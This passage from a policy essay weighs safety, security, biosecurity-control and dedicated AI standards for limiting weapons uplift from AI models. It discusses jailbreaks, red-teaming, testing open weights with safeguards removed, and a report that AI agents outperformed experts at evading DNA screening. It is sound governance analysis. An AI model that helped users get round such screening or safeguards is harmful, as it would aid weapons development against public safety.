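The argument for security standards is that misuse is deliberate. Qi and colleagues write that a one-in-a-million accident may happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions. Security engineers expect this. They employ people to attack their own systems, repair weaknesses as they appear and continue this work after the product is sold. They also already know how to protect valuable files from thieves.

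Several recent definitions place misuse under security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) divides the two fields by intent, with unintended harm under safety and deliberate misuse under security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from NVIDIA, also puts "adversarial threats and misuse" under security. Britain seemed to take the same view in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, according to Singhal, refocused it on national security and crime.

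The new name is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute still describes its mission as research on both safety and security. Its 2025 report covers two subjects that don't require an attacker, models that might escape human control and people who turn to AI for emotional support.

Lin and colleagues' definitions also do not clearly classify a model's compliance with a harmful request. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's "data, algorithms, or operations", and a plain question attacks none of these. Their summary of chatbots, however, lists avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing intentional misuse under security, so supplying weapons instructions to a user who asks for them falls under both.

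A defender of the security approach could reply that if the developer forbids weapons work, every request for it is an unauthorised use, whether or not the user needs a jailbreak. This is a good reply, and IEC 62443 treats employees who act against a plant's policy in a similar way. But this approach covers only what the policy forbids, so a developer could make its model more secure on paper by deleting the rule, even though the model would still help the same people. The approach works properly only if someone other than the developer writes the rule.

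Security engineers also cannot protect a secret that other people can work out for themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) introduced a test of whether AI agents can re-create specialised biological tools from limited published information. Some developers hold back details of such tools to prevent misuse. If agents can fill in the gaps, restricting access to the original will do much less to prevent misuse, even if nobody steals it.

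A security standard would also have to define what counts as passing. Qi and colleagues note that security researchers tend to reject a defence once a single attack succeeds. The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so all of them would fail by that rule. A usable standard would have to measure how much effort an attack takes, as the TARA does, and someone would have to set the level of effort required for a system to pass.

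### Control of weapons and materials

An attacker who gets advice from a model still has to make a physical weapon, however they gained access to the model. This is the main argument for leaving uplift to the bodies that already control pathogens, chemicals and synthetic DNA. Controls on materials also work against attackers who use a textbook instead of a model.

Suppose better screening of DNA orders, with no change to the model, halves the success rates to 0.2% with the model and 0.05% without it. The model then adds 20 × (0.002 − 0.0005) = 0.03 successes a year instead of 0.06, and total expected successes fall from 0.08 to 0.04 a year.

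Governments also have resources that a standards committee lacks, such as police, intelligence about real attackers and places to keep secrets. Some are funding this approach. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British laboratory that will use AI to strengthen resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million from government funding and company commitments. Resilience also helps against natural epidemics, which makes it easier to justify when the size of the uplift is so uncertain.

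The obvious objection is that the material controls have gaps, and models may help people find them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on several tasks, including evading DNA screening. Gounder points to gaps in American screening and in the federal rules on risky research. In the five cases Anthropic reported, the company blocked the conversations without any law requiring it to. Screening customers would also be a weak defence against scientists who work at real institutions and order materials as part of their jobs. Staff checks and inventories inside the laboratory might work better against them.

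A government could go further and treat the model itself as a controlled item, like plutonium, by licensing whoever holds the weights of a dangerous model and inspecting how they store them. This would help against theft when few organisations hold copies, but it would be close to useless once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. A licence would also restrict much ordinary work, since the same model that could help with a weapon also writes software and answers homework questions. Custody controls therefore suit models that a developer has not released. For released models, it remains better to control the materials needed to make a weapon.

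### A standard for AI misuse that draws on all three

Qi and colleagues want developers to use both disciplines and to say so explicitly. Narayanan, one of the co-authors, denies that safety is a property of a model, so that view is evidently compatible with wanting developers to work on both.

Medical device regulation offers a good precedent for explicitly including attackers in safety standards. American manufacturers already had to manage risks under safety rules that did not exclude attackers, but this was not enough to make them consider cybersecurity. The Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance in 2014, and Congress followed with legislation in 2022.

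A dedicated standard could assign each route to weapons uplift to the specialists who know how to handle it. It would use safety methods to determine what a model should know and which requests it should refuse, and security methods to address jailbreaks and protect the weights. For open weights, the standard could require the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed, because an attacker will use that version. Biosecurity specialists would define the attackers and explain which steps toward a weapon are the hardest, so that testers don't spend time on model assistance that makes no difference. NIST AI 800-1 already contains much of this.

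The most serious objection is that standards take too long to write. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study used models from mid-2025. The results came out in February 2026, and by November Rodriguez and colleagues reported that newer models avoided several of the earlier models' mistakes. The second edition of the carmakers' security standard will take at least three years. If a committee took that long to write a numerical limit on uplift into a standard, it would be regulating models that were no longer in use.

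A standard should set the method, the baseline and the duties, but leave the threshold and the list of attackers to a public body that can change them within weeks. Nuclear plants already work in much this way, using a threat description from the state. This would also meet Singhal's complaint, provided that the public body makes the decisions itself rather than just approving what developers propose.

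Another worry is that no one will take responsibility for a standard that combines safety, security and biosecurity. Safety and security teams that follow IEC TR 63069 can each assume that the other has dealt with a problem, and adding biosecurity specialists gives them one more group to rely on. Compliance is the most likely to be neglected, since it involves no breach for the security team to notice and no biological material for the biosecurity team to find. The standard would have to make one person in the company responsible for all four routes.

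On balance, the dedicated standard has the strongest case, though mainly because of compliance and open weights. Developers don't need to wait for it before protecting their weights or testing their safeguards, because existing security standards already cover how to do most of that work.

### Who acts, what counts as proof and who checks

The choice of family would change what happens inside and outside a company. The table shows the likely arrangement under each family, based on how the families work in other fields.

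| Family | Who must act | What counts as proof | What the public sees | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | The developer, mostly before release | An estimate that the remaining risk is tolerable | Hazards, test methods and remaining risks | Product certifiers and market regulators |
| Security | The developer and anyone who hosts the model, as long as people use it | Capable testers fail, or need a great deal of effort | General measures; weaknesses only after repair | Security testers bound to confidentiality |
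| Weapons and biosecurity control | The state, suppliers and laboratories; developers if they need a licence | Complete records, and protection against attackers the state describes | Very little | Government inspectors |
| Dedicated AI standard | The developer, with named duties for hosts and the state | Uplift trials and attack tests together | Methods and summaries, with dangerous details kept for the regulator | Independent assessors with access to weapons specialists |

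A developer's liability might change as well. Qi and colleagues suggest that under American law, a company with no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model causes. If the company had followed best practice and a user got past the safeguards anyway, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. So the developer's liability for the same poisoning could depend on whether the poisoner needed a jailbreak. Courts have no settled best practice to apply, but any of the four families could supply one, which would help careful developers defend themselves and help victims sue careless ones.

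Proof is the hardest part of the comparison to settle. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, asks how far existing biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real risk. The gap between the computer-based trials and the laboratory trial suggests that they are far from providing one. A product safety regulator would want to close that gap before accepting a low estimate, which would require larger laboratory trials, with both novices and people who have some training, repeated whenever models improve. A security assessor could do without these trials, because they can show that a safeguard fails without knowing how many people will die as a result.

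The old conflict between openness and secrecy remains whichever family of standards is used, but researchers have found ways to compromise. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' trial before authorising publication. The AI Security Institute publishes trends but withholds the details of its most dangerous tests. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, from which the public can learn what a company has promised but not whether its tests were any good.

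At present a developer usually designs the test, runs it and decides what the result means. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its Mythos 5.1 model, encourages the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. An outside auditor would need access to the model without its safeguards and enough knowledge of weapons to recognise dangerous help. Few ordinary certification firms employ people with that knowledge, and governments that do may be reluctant to lend them.
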